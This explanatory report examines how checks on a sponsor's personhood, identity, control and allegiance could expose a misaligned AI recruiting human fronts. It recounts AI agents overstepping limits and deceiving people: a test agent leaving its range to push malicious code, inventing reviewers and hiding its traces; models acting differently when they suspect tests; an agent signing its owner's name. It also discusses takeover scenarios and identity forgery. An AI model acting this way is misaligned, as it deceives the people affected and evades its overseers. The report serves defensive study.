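# Identity checks that would expose an AI posing as a human sponsor

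## What a check on a sponsor has to establish

Identity checks on a sponsor are the steps people take between receiving an offer and acting on it. A sponsor, such as a donor, employer or investor, offers money, work or backing and asks for something in return. Suppose a researcher in water chemistry gets an email from a foundation she has never heard of. The writer signs as its programme officer, mentions one of her papers and offers $2,000 for a short review of the field, with a longer contract if the review goes well. The foundation has a website and an address abroad. Before she answers, she can search for the officer's name, call a reference, look the foundation up in a register, or ask for a video call or a meeting. If she accepts, her bank may run its own checks.

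People have long checked sponsors' identities to catch fraudsters and spies. Writers on AI safety have added that a sponsor could also be a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such an AI might need people to act for it, and might pose as a human sponsor to recruit them.

People already receive letters much like the foundation's, though so far the suspected senders are human. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) described two in June 2026, in *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*. One was sent to ICIJ reporters by a firm that said it was based in Singapore. The sender, "William Harrison", offered $300 an article plus bonuses and named no topic. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese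 name. The same month, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a bulletin on how Chinese military intelligence recruits through job platforms. The officers pose as staff of consultancies and think tanks, interview candidates only by video or not at all, and ask for reports for unnamed clients.

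### Four claims in one email

The programme officer's email contains four claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the next.

- Personhood: a human being is on the other end.
- Identity: that human is who they say they are.
- Control: that human controls the organisation and the money, or answers to someone who does.
- Allegiance: they act for whom they say they act for.

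A passport shown on camera is meant to establish both that someone is a real person and who they are. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by describing a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without showing which one. An issuer grants the credential after a process with an offline part, such as an appearance in person, and a website that later asks for it learns only that the visitor holds a valid one. If the programme officer could present such a credential, the researcher would know that a human being had once enrolled, but not the officer's name or whether the foundation had any money. The researcher also could not be sure that the human was still at the keyboard, since, as Adler and colleagues concede, a person can verify an account and then hand it over to an AI.

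Checks of a face or a document do more to establish identity, but they depend on the picture being genuine. AI can make or alter images, sound and video, known as synthetic media, including deepfakes, which imitate a real or invented person. In 2024 Adler and colleagues listed selfies with a matching driving licence among the checks that AI could spoof. They expected that people on video calls would soon be unable to tell a real person from a disguised or wholly simulated one.

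To establish who controls a sponsor, the researcher has to look into companies and bank accounts. A shell company is a registered company with no staff or business of its own, and its entry in the register can be valid but tell her very little. She would want to know the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever the register says. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require banks and some other firms to identify their customers and the owners behind them, but the bank keeps what it learns. The researcher sees only that some bank opened an account for somebody. According to the Five Eyes bulletin, recruits often received their pay from the account of an individual they had never met. Even if a bank had identified that individual correctly, the recruits still wouldn't know who was hiring them.

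Allegiance is the hardest of the four to test. A consultant can be a real person, use her real name, own her firm and still be working for a client she conceals. Lawyers call the party who gives authority the principal and the one who acts on it the agent. Company registers record owners and directors, but no public register lists every principal for whom a person has agreed to act. The Five Eyes bulletin describes recruiters with unnamed clients, and a recruit could confirm such a recruiter's face, name and company without learning who the client is.

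A sponsor that cannot truthfully make all four claims needs a false front to hide who it is. The front can be an invented person or organisation, or a real one serving as cover.

### Which of the claims an AI would fail

If an AI is working alone, the claim of personhood is false because there is no programme officer. Software writes the emails, and synthetic media supply the face and voice. The other claims are then false too, so the researcher has four chances to catch the deception.

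A researcher is less likely to expose an AI sponsor if it pays a human to act as its front. A hired front is a real person paid to lend a name, signature, face or physical presence to someone who stays hidden. A hired programme officer can take the video call, show a valid passport and come to lunch. The only false part is whom the officer really works for, and the officer may not know that it is false. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal analysis of AI agents that hire people through platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork, Krook (2026) points out that the people hired might carry out part of a crime without knowing there is one. An officer in that position isn't lying about the foundation, so a researcher who relies on her sense of the officer's honesty will be reassured. She will be right about the officer but wrong about the sponsor.

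In another arrangement, described by Adler and colleagues, an AI agent accurately presents itself as an AI agent but pretends to serve a user who does not exist. An email from "the assistant of" a private donor would fit this description. If asked whether it is a machine, the agent truthfully says yes, and its false claims are all about the donor.

| Who is behind the email | Personhood | Identity | Control | Allegiance |
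|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI writing as an invented officer | false | false | false | false |
| An AI behind a hired front who uses their own name | true | true | false | false |
| An AI posing as the assistant of an invented donor | not claimed | false | false | false |
| A human spy posing as a recruiter | true | false | varies | false |
| A genuine foundation | true | true | true | true |

A test for synthetic media is relevant to the first row of the table but hardly at all to the second. The false fronts in the table are all most alike in the two right-hand columns, whether a spy or an AI is behind them. This is some reason to put effort into checking the organisation and its money even when the person on the screen seems real.

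### Exposure without a culprit

Most successful checks will show the researcher that the foundation is not what its officer says it is, but they will seldom show what it is instead. The second name on "Harrison's" WhatsApp account was good evidence of a false front, but it didn't indicate whether a person or a language model had typed the messages. ICIJ suspected Chinese intelligence because of the wider pattern of approaches.

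Even investigators with better data than any recruit would have cannot always tell whether a sponsor is human. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents can post paid tasks for people. They collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on one day in February 2026 and used account identifiers assigned by the platform's server to determine how each was submitted. They found that 99 tasks (32.7%) had come through software interfaces and the rest through the ordinary website. The field meant to identify the type of poster read "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 submitted through software interfaces. Mehta and Deshkumar concluded that workers had "no reliable signal" of whether their employer was a person, an AI agent or an automated pipeline. The researchers could not fully determine this either,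 since a person can post through a software interface and a program can drive a web browser.

Whether the sponsor is a human or an AI matters less to the researcher's own decision than it seems. If she declines the sponsor's request because the foundation's story is false, the sponsor doesn't get what it needs either way. In July 2026, an AI agent being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invented identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) indicates that it was enough for the maintainer to refuse the code.

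One refusal protects only one target, though. The 303 tasks in the RentAHuman sample drew 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per task, so a sponsor who loses one candidate there has others. Exposure does more when the person who discovers the false identity reports it to an employer, platform or bank that can close the account behind it. Whether the sponsor is a human or an AI begins to matter at that stage, because the police can look for a human fraudster, but stopping an AI also requires finding the computers it runs on and the people responsible for them.

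### Why an AI might want helpers, and why it might hide

Holden Karnofsky described the scenario in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a widely read essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems had turned on people, and asked how they could win without bodies. In his account, they would be vulnerable because humans could switch off the servers they run on. One way the systems could avoid this is by recruiting human allies to rent servers and buy property in their own names. Authorities would then find it hard to notice anything wrong, because on paper everything would belong to a human. Karnofsky called this part of the essay speculative, and it isn't based on an observed case.

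The more ordinary reasons are easier to check. A person can drive a car, move an object and meet someone face to face. Krook adds that a person can use their senses, as when an AI agent asks a courier whether some food smells bad. A person also has legal standing, while the law treats an AI as software or property, so an AI cannot own a company or be a party to a lease. Some people have access to a laboratory or an employer's internal systems, which computing power cannot provide. People also have accounts, and Krook notes that somebody has to give an AI agent card details or a login before it can hire anyone on a labour platform.

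In Karnofsky's scenario, an AI has an obvious motive for concealment, because it would risk being shut down if its aims became known. Even an AI with nothing else to hide would have a reason to claim to be human if it wanted cooperation and did not mind lying, because people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. Researchers call this effect the machine penalty, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the field, treats it as a recurrent finding. Much of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the experiment reported in *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played against AI agents labelled as humans, language models or rule-following programs. They cooperated most with the agents labelled as human, and were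 more willing to restore trust with them than with agents labelled as language models.

### The objection that an AI could simply ask

An AI might not need to lie to win human allies. Karnofsky's list of ways it could win them includes "genuine promises" of better treatment once the AIs are in charge, as well as deception and threats. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI could get outside help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, "or even just asking". As evidence, they cite the users who campaigned for GPT-4o's return after OpenAI withdrew it, although the model had made no attempt to organise them. Many people also seem willing to work for AIs. RentAHuman, a site that advertises itself as a place where AI agents hire humans,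 reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch.

The machine penalty is also less solid than the label experiments suggest. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot, sometimes with the chance to exchange messages. A single exchange was enough to sustain cooperation, and once people could communicate, they cooperated with the AI no less than with a human. The most common strategy was tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move) against a human and cooperating every time against the AI. A sponsor that recruits by email communicates from the start, so this result is closer to the researcher's situation than a game without messages.

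People who are willing to work for an AI may still refuse to work for one that has escaped its developers' control. The players in these games faced small stakes and a chatbot that researchers had set up for them, and most RentAHuman workers presumably expect some person to be behind the agent that pays. An AI that admitted to having escaped would lose the recruits who object, and any of them might report it. It would lose fewer recruits and run less risk of being reported if it admitted to being an AI but lied about whose wishes it carries out. Checks on control and allegiance still apply to that lie.

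If the AI is completely open with a helper about being the sponsor, an identity check by the helper has nothing to expose. The AI is hidden instead from the people the helper deals with. A willing helper who opens a bank account, registers a foundation or writes to a researcher on the AI's behalf acts as a hired front, so the bank, the registrar and the researcher have to judge the same four claims about the helper.

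## What AI agents have done when they needed an identity or a helper

The best-documented case of an AI agent inventing people to influence a real one is the July 2026 incident at AISI, in which a software maintainer refused to approve malicious code. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. It offered the maintainer a bug fix rather than money or a job, so the incident is evidence about invented identities more than about invented sponsors. Evidence of AI agents hiring people is weaker and comes mainly from a marketplace where few workers seem to have found work.

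### The July 2026 incident

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of the runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic, took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent of one another.

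That agent had searched the internet for software connected with its task and chosen a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project's maintainers had nothing to do with the test. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report of what the agent did next. It opened an account and submitted malicious code presented as a fix for a crash, then emailed both maintainers under invented names. When another GitHub user warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it from the first account. It then used a second account to pose as an unconnected reviewer who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. It had planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so that the second would look independent. It then used the first account to thank the second for "the independent verification". According to AISI, the agent also edited its earlier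 activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

Anyone who had looked for a second opinion on the first account would have found one written by the same agent. The code gave the agent away. A member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose, and the maintainer refused to approve it. The researcher in water chemistry could similarly examine what the foundation wants her to write and who could use it, whatever she thinks of its programme officer.

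The agent's real identity came to light because AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team shut down the runs within an hour and later worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had approached. A person approached by a sponsor can't see such activity on the sponsor's machines.

In another run, a Mythos 5 agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts, so an account with a consistent history may have had several agents behind it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six providers of internet services and solved four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors.

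### How far the test conditions explain it

AISI's setup had made the agents' behaviour easier. AISI had given them open access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests in the public versions of the models. In a number of runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

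The faulty prompts don't fully explain the behavior, because agents in some runs behaved the same way with all the instructions they needed. The behavior also depended on the model. Anthropic replayed the run from a point before the attack, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

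It is harder to establish whether the agent thought it was deceiving real people. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, the agent thought it more likely that "we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". Yet it called the maintainers "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If it believed they were simulated characters, the incident would be weak evidence about whether an AI would deceive a person to get help.

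A follow-up study by AISI staff, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), makes sincere confusion a less convincing excuse. On long tasks, agents periodically condense their history into a summary and continue from it. The investigators took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or preparations for one, in every run. When the investigators asked it separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

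Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model was using a form of motivated reasoning, favoring the conclusion that let the task continue over the one the evidence supported. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, and every one supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. In the most common, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Mythos 5 had, in effect, run an identity check on the maintainer and counted evidence consistent with either a human or an AI as evidence of an AI. The researcher would make the same mistake if she took the foundation's tidy website as proof that it was genuine, because a fake foundation would have one too.

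Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the motive was to finish an assigned task. They found no sign that Mythos 5 wanted money, allies or freedom from its developers, which are the aims in Karnofsky's scenario. They acknowledge that their explanation has weak points, because it relies heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning and they had no details of how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. AISI has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the transcripts for its own review.

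To see whether other models would do the same, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight of them on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. In each, the model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. They measured how often the model instead tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of public software. They also examined the reasons models gave for stopping before that point.

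| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
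| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

In some runs, models created a fake identity but did not go on to influence a human reviewer. Opus 4.8 created one in 54 of its 200 runs but went on to influence a reviewer in only 11, perhaps because it often ran out of space for its long reasoning.

The low rates for the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret because those models often suspected an alignment test and may have behaved better as a result. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it might act differently when it believes that real people are involved.

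The right-hand column bears more directly on identity checks. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on the attack after failing to obtain an email account and a GitHub account. Even a simple sign-up check can evidently stop a model when concern about harm has not. These runs don't show how often such checks would do so on real websites, because another AI model made up the websites' responses.

### An early test of forged identity documents

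A sponsor that wants a bank account usually has to pass a stricter check than a CAPTCHA. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, April 2025) tested five models on a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check, and they struggled with it. Each model had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. AISI built the benchmark, which has 86 tasks in 20 families, to measure the abilities an AI would need to copy itself and keep running outside human control. The KYC check tests one of these abilities, obtaining resources.

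According to the blog post on AISI's *RepliBench*, the models failed this evaluation completely, and the identity cards they made were often far too simple. They did much better at renting computing power and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families when allowed ten attempts at each task, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions.

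AISI concluded that such models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers". An AI therefore has a reason to hire a person as a front, who could pass the check that the models failed.

The result is dated, because Black and colleagues tested only models from early 2025 or before. AISI expected later models to score substantially better on the KYC task, since image generators had improved after it ran the test. Some failures across RepliBench may also have had little to do with ability. Models sometimes skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious, refused to continue when they noticed they were in a simulation, or claimed to have finished without having done anything. An AI pursuing the bank account for its own purposes might try harder.

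### Who was hiring on RentAHuman

RentAHuman advertised itself as the place for an AI to find a human enabler. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 offers to software interfaces. Of these, 52 came from programs using a key issued by the platform, and 47 came through a connection designed for AI agents.

Neither route proves that an AI decided to hire anyone, since a person can post with a key or approve each step an AI agent proposes. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for further signs of automation. One account had posted 20 offers, typically 28 seconds apart, under three different display names. Other accounts reused nearly identical titles. Some offers gave workers an address for their results that works only for a program on the poster's own computer. These are good reasons to think that software posted the offers, but a human fraudster with a script would leave the same traces. Mehta and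 Deshkumar class the autonomous agent with misaligned goals as only "partially observed".

The wording of a few offers suggests more strongly that an AI wrote them. An account called "Clawdia" wanted someone to hand an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another, "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." A third, called "Cursor Agent", posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a programming tool and possibly without the programmer's knowledge. If AIs wrote these offers, they made little effort to hide it. All three accounts used the connection designed for AI agents, though a person could have used it too and chosen the same names.

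Four of the 303 offers were for people to stand in for somebody else professionally, at a median rate of $60 an hour. The poster of the most explicit one wanted a native English speaker to represent a profile in job interviews and in daily communication with colleagues, and asked for discretion. A related offer from the same poster drew 72 applications. Anyone who took such a job would be a hired front. The offers don't establish that any AI was looking for one, but they suggest that finding applicants would not be the difficult part.

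Hiring seems to have been rare, though Mehta and Deshkumar give inconsistent figures for it. One table puts the share of places filled at 0.8%, while the totals in their text (295 of 12,049) work out at 2.4%. They also give two totals for applications, 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in the table. Of the 37 offers marked as completed, 35 had no worker assigned. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

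The German newspaper Die Zeit came to a harsher verdict. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, retells journalist Eva Wolfangel's investigation. One of her sources, business informatics researcher Christopher Helm, found the platform's internal data unprotected and downloaded it. Every worker profile showed zero bookings. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, so the platform's claim of 539,000 registered workers is poor evidence of how many people are willing to work for AIs.

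Wolfangel also looked into Memeothy, a supposed AI agent that had become the best-known employer on the site. Three people who had publicly claimed to work for it told her that they had approached it themselves and communicated with it through direct messages on X. When Die Zeit wrote to Memeothy through RentAHuman, it took more than a week to reply and proposed moving to X because of "technical problems". According to Artificial Studio, this strongly suggested that a human was behind the account. That would mean a person was posing as an AI employer, the reverse of the case that concerns the researcher.

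Helm counted zero bookings, while the other study found a few filled places. Both can be right if the platform recorded bookings separately from places filled in public offers, which its design makes plausible. Artificial Studio's claim that the AI agents supposedly doing the hiring were nowhere to be found is too strong, because 47 offers came through the connection for AI agents. Some of those offers may well have been real attempts by AI agents to hire people, but neither investigation confirmed one that ended with a worker doing the job and getting paid.

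### An agent that used its owner's name

An AI agent running a business can need outsiders' cooperation even if it hires no one. *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes an agent called Cass. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave it email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks. Cass designed a mug and opened an online shop without being shown how. Its makers then told it they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. It wrote to a newspaper's technology editor and pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London, but sold nothing.

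Cass told the editor that it was an AI and that it faced deletion in the morning, an appeal it could not have made while posing as a human shopkeeper. It had been less open earlier in the experiment, when Fry and Maginnis asked it to report a pothole. It complained to the local authority and then, without being asked, wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name.

A check on that letter would have confirmed most of what it claimed. Fry is a real person, the MP represents her, and Cass was acting for her. Only Fry could have told the MP that she had not written the letter, and the MP would have had to reach her using contact details that did not come from the letter. Using a real person's name in this way requires no forged document or synthetic face. A sponsor's assistant could do the same with a real donor's name, and the donor might not find out until someone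 called to thank them.

An agent that starts out working for its owner may not keep doing so. Fry joined a group chat with Cass from another phone number, posing as an engineer called George. The team had already warned Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. "George" claimed that Cass was about to lose its memory and could recover it only by disclosing everything. Cass gave him its usernames and passwords, then posted them on a public website. After that, anyone who had seen them could have sent messages from Cass's accounts.

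Neither the AISI incident nor Fry's experiment involved an AI that kept posing as a human sponsor on its own initiative, and none of the offers on RentAHuman has been shown to come from such an AI. The closest case is the agent in the July incident, which maintained that its invented reviewers were real when publicly challenged, but had no money to offer and no supposed organisation behind it. Evidence of how well each check works against a false sponsor therefore has to come from fronts that people have run.

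## Searching for the sponsor's past and calling references

Anyone who has worked for ten years has left traces that other people keep, such as a payroll entry or a line in an old conference programme. A background check means finding those traces and asking the people who keep them to confirm them. It may take only an afternoon, and the sponsor doesn't have to cooperate or even know about it. It mainly tests identity, one of the four claims in the programme officer's email.

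### Running the check

Suppose the officer's online profile lists eight years at a well-known water charity before joining the foundation. The researcher would first search for the officer's name and the charity's together, because the name alone may bring up dozens of other people. A staff list in one of the charity's old annual reports would be independent evidence for the officer's account, whereas the foundation's website or a profile the officer wrote would add nothing to the claims in the email.

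The researcher would then make an independent call-back, asking the charity whether the officer had worked there and using a phone number she had found herself. If she rang a number from the officer's email instead, the officer or an accomplice could answer it. The charity might decline to discuss former staff with a stranger, but it might agree to forward a message. That would be more useful anyway, since a false sponsor can borrow a real person's name and career. If the charity's former employee replied that she had never heard of the foundation, the researcher would know that the officer was an impostor.

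A reverse image search takes a minute. The researcher uploads the officer's photograph, and the search engine lists pages that show the same or similar pictures. A stolen photograph may appear on one of those pages under its owner's name.

Next she would look for the oldest trace of the officer published by someone else, and compare its date with the claimed career. If the officer claims a long career but every trace dates from this spring, the mismatch needs explaining. The date has to come from an independent record, such as an archived copy of a page or a printed programme, because whoever runs a website can put any date on it.

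References come last. If the officer names two scientists he says the foundation has funded, the researcher should ignore any contact details he provides and call the scientists through their universities. She should ask whether they received the money, what they did for it, and how they first came into contact with the foundation.

### The investor behind Tenet Media

In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to launder money and to act as unregistered foreign agents. The indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (2024), describes a false sponsor in unusual detail. Prosecutors allege that RT put nearly $10 million into an American video company through foreign shell companies, with an invented European investor, "Eduard Grigoriann", as cover.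 They did not name the company, but Bloomberg's *Russia Used a Fake Investor to Dupe Influencers, US Says* (2024) matched their description to Tenet Media, a Tennessee firm that paid right-wing commentators to make videos.

No court has tested these allegations. *The Canadians Tied to a Russian Influence Scandal Are Back* (St. Denis, 2026) reports that the two defendants are probably still in Russia and that the Justice Department has never released an update on the prosecution. In June 2026, CJR's *The Battle for the American Mind* described the case as open "but in paralysis". Prosecutors have not charged Tenet's founders, Lauren Chen and Liam Donovan, and Chen calls the allegations untrue. She has also claimed that prosecutors closed their investigation of her and the company, in a statement relayed in Fandom Pulse's *Culture Commentator Lauren Chen Accuses Biden Administration & US Government*.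 A department spokesperson told St. Denis that the department could not discuss any investigations. Tenet's commentators have all said they did not know about the Russian money.

Prosecutors say two of those commentators, whom they call Commentator-1 and Commentator-2, were deceived. By their account, one of the founders approached both early in 2023 on Grigoriann's behalf. Commentator-1 wanted closer to $5 million a year, and Commentator-2 wanted $100,000 for each weekly episode. The founder warned the investor's side that advertising and sponsors would hardly cover these fees. A supposed representative of Grigoriann replied that they would love to go ahead.

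Both commentators tried to find out who was paying. Commentator-2 asked Grigoriann to call his cellphone, and another representative proposed WhatsApp or Zoom instead. The call took place, but Commentator-2 still wanted to know more about the company. Commentator-1 asked for material about the investor. The founder passed on the request, suggesting press releases, interviews or a LinkedIn profile, and received a link to the planned company's LinkedIn page. Commentator-1 kept insisting, and in May, about nine weeks after his request, the representative supplied a one-page profile.

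According to the profile, Grigoriann was an "accomplished finance professional" who had held senior posts in Brussels and France at a multinational bank. Bloomberg adds that the profile said he was born in Brussels in 1975 and came with a picture of a man looking out of the window of a private jet. The only complaint from Commentator-1 that prosecutors report was about the phrase "social justice", which the founder guessed he took for a liberal's term. Commentator-1 seems to have read the profile as a statement of the investor's politics, but he could also have checked its claims with the bank.

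He signed for $400,000 a month, with a $100,000 signing bonus, and went on to make about 130 videos.

### What each check would have shown

The commentators had much less evidence than the prosecutors, who had emails, search histories and login records. Most of the mistakes made by the people behind Grigoriann reached only the founder, whom prosecutors accuse of helping with the deception.

| Check or clue | What it showed | Who could have known before the contracts |
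|---|---|---|
| Searching for the name, alone and with the bank's | No such person, as of August 2024 | Anyone; the founder ran both searches in April 2023 |
| Asking the bank | Its American affiliate had no record of him | Anyone the bank was willing to answer |
| Asking for material about him | A one-page profile from his own side, after nine weeks | Commentator-1 |
| Asking for an ordinary phone call | An offer of WhatsApp or Zoom | Commentator-2 |
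| Reading his representatives' emails | One misspelt his surname at least four times | The founder |
| Comparing sender and signature | Another representative signed as Grigoriann | The founder and a possible recruit |
| Watching the clock | He was an hour early by Paris time | The founder and Commentator-1's assistant |
| Comparing login records | Grigoriann and a representative shared an internet address | Investigators |

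The most vivid of these clues is an apparent time-zone mistake. Grigoriann, who supposedly lived in Paris, had set a Zoom meeting for 5 p.m. there. He wrote "I am there guys" at 3:58 p.m. Paris time, which was 4:58 p.m. in Moscow. About two minutes later, according to the indictment, he searched Google for the time in Paris, then apologised and blamed his calendar.

People misread calendars, though, and assistants misspell names. The offer to use WhatsApp is even weaker evidence, since many Europeans use it for ordinary calls. The prosecutors note that both apps can hide a caller's location, but a regular call to Commentator-2's cellphone would also have proved little, because callers can fake the number that appears on the screen. Commentator-2 would have learned more by calling the bank's switchboard and asking for a colleague of Grigoriann's.

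The empty search is stronger evidence. A rich man may avoid publicity, but a former director of private banking at a multinational bank would normally appear somewhere, if only in an old staff announcement. The bank's answer is stronger still, because a bank has records of its employees. Prosecutors cite only the American affiliate, though, and it would have been more direct to ask the offices in Brussels and France where he claimed to have worked. They don't mention anyone making such an enquiry before the contracts.

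In a commentary carried by TheWrap, Alex Kantrowitz argued that basic due diligence would have exposed Grigoriann and that the money was too good to turn down. The first claim is well supported, but the second is a plausible guess, because the indictment contains nothing about Commentator-1's reasons. It does show that he asked for outside evidence and accepted a document from the investor's own side instead.

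He could also have searched for the founder who was vouching for the investor. Prosecutors say this founder had written about 25 opinion articles for RT's website, which had a page listing the founder as a contributor. Bloomberg found Chen listed there, with her latest article dated February 2022. The articles would have been a good reason to press harder about a backer nobody could find, although they didn't show who owned Tenet, and writing for RT doesn't make someone its front.

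### References that the sponsor supplies

The founder was in effect Grigoriann's referee and had a financial interest in the answer. The draft contract for finding commentators offered $8,000 a month plus a percentage of each deal. Researchers who call a reference should therefore ask whether the referee gains anything if they accept the offer.

Other referees don't exist. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes accounts the company banned for using its models to invent applicants for remote jobs. The activity resembled schemes that Microsoft and Google had linked to North Korea, though OpenAI could not determine where the operators were. The operators generated résumés and profiles for the applicants, then a second set of personas to give them references and recommend them to employers. An employer who wrote to such a referee would have been writing to the people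 behind the applicant. OpenAI saw only a small part of the operation and did not estimate how many employers were fooled.

The same operators also tried to recruit real people to lend their identities so that the applicants could pass background checks. The operators could write a reference themselves, but a background check may draw on records that someone else holds, and they evidently thought they needed a person with a real history to pass one.

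A false sponsor could also invent grantees to reassure the researcher. The agent in the July 2026 incident did something similar when it posed as an independent reviewer of its own code. Since one AI can answer as any number of referees, three favorable references are no better evidence than one if the sponsor supplied all the addresses. The researcher gets better evidence from a single grantee she reaches through a university switchboard.

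Even a real and honest referee can mislead the researcher, because a past grantee can tell her how the foundation treats the people it funds but usually can't say who it works for. Tenet paid about $8.7 million to the production companies of three of its commentators. If a later recruit had asked any of them about Grigoriann, they could have truthfully said that the money arrived, but the recruit would not have learned where it came from.

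In a second report, published in June 2025 under the same main title, OpenAI noted that such operators had given their personas invented careers at prominent companies. Such careers make a résumé more attractive but also easier to check, because a prominent company has a switchboard and a personnel department. By then the operators were trying to automate writing résumés to match particular job descriptions. OpenAI pointed out that using its models at every step had also exposed the operators, because the company could see each stage of their work. A misaligned AI on its developer's servers might give itself away like this, but if it ran on computers the developer couldn't monitor, the researcher would have to rely on her own calls.

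### Experts with bylines and no past

A sponsor may offer publications as proof of a career. "Oliver Taylor", who described himself as a student at the University of Birmingham, had published about half a dozen articles and blog posts. He appeared in outlets including The Jerusalem Post and the Times of Israel, according to Jewish News' *News outlets covering Israel found to have run ‘deepfake’ op-eds*. In one article he accused Mazen Masri, an academic in London, and Masri's wife, the campaigner Ryvka Barnard, of sympathising with terrorists, which they deny. Masri was puzzled that a student would single them out, so he looked up Taylor's photograph and thought something about the face was wrong. He alerted Reuters.

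The agency's reporters then ran much the same checks the researcher would. The university had no record of Taylor, and they found almost no trace of him online apart from an account on the question-and-answer site Quora. The New Arab's *Deepfake social media account used to attack Palestinian academic, experts say* reports that the British phone number he had given to editors produced an error message and that nobody answered Reuters's emails to him. An editor could have discovered that the number didn't work before publishing anything. Several outlets did publish him, and each byline could help persuade the next editor that another editor had already checked him.

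Six experts consulted for Reuters' *Deepfake used to attack activist couple shows new disinformation frontier* (2020) said the photograph looked like a deepfake. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, pointed to distortions in the background and glitches around the neck and collar. Checking with the university is now more reliable than looking for such flaws, because image generators have improved a great deal since 2020 and a face without visible glitches is no longer much evidence that the person exists.

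Reverse image search has lost some of its value for a similar reason. It works when a false sponsor has copied an existing picture. Tech.eu's *Ponzi 2.0* (2023) describes a half-hour search into the investment firm Hedonova that found the chief investment officer's photograph on stock photo sites. A newly generated face has no original to find. A match under another name is still strong evidence of a false front, but researchers can now conclude very little from finding no match.

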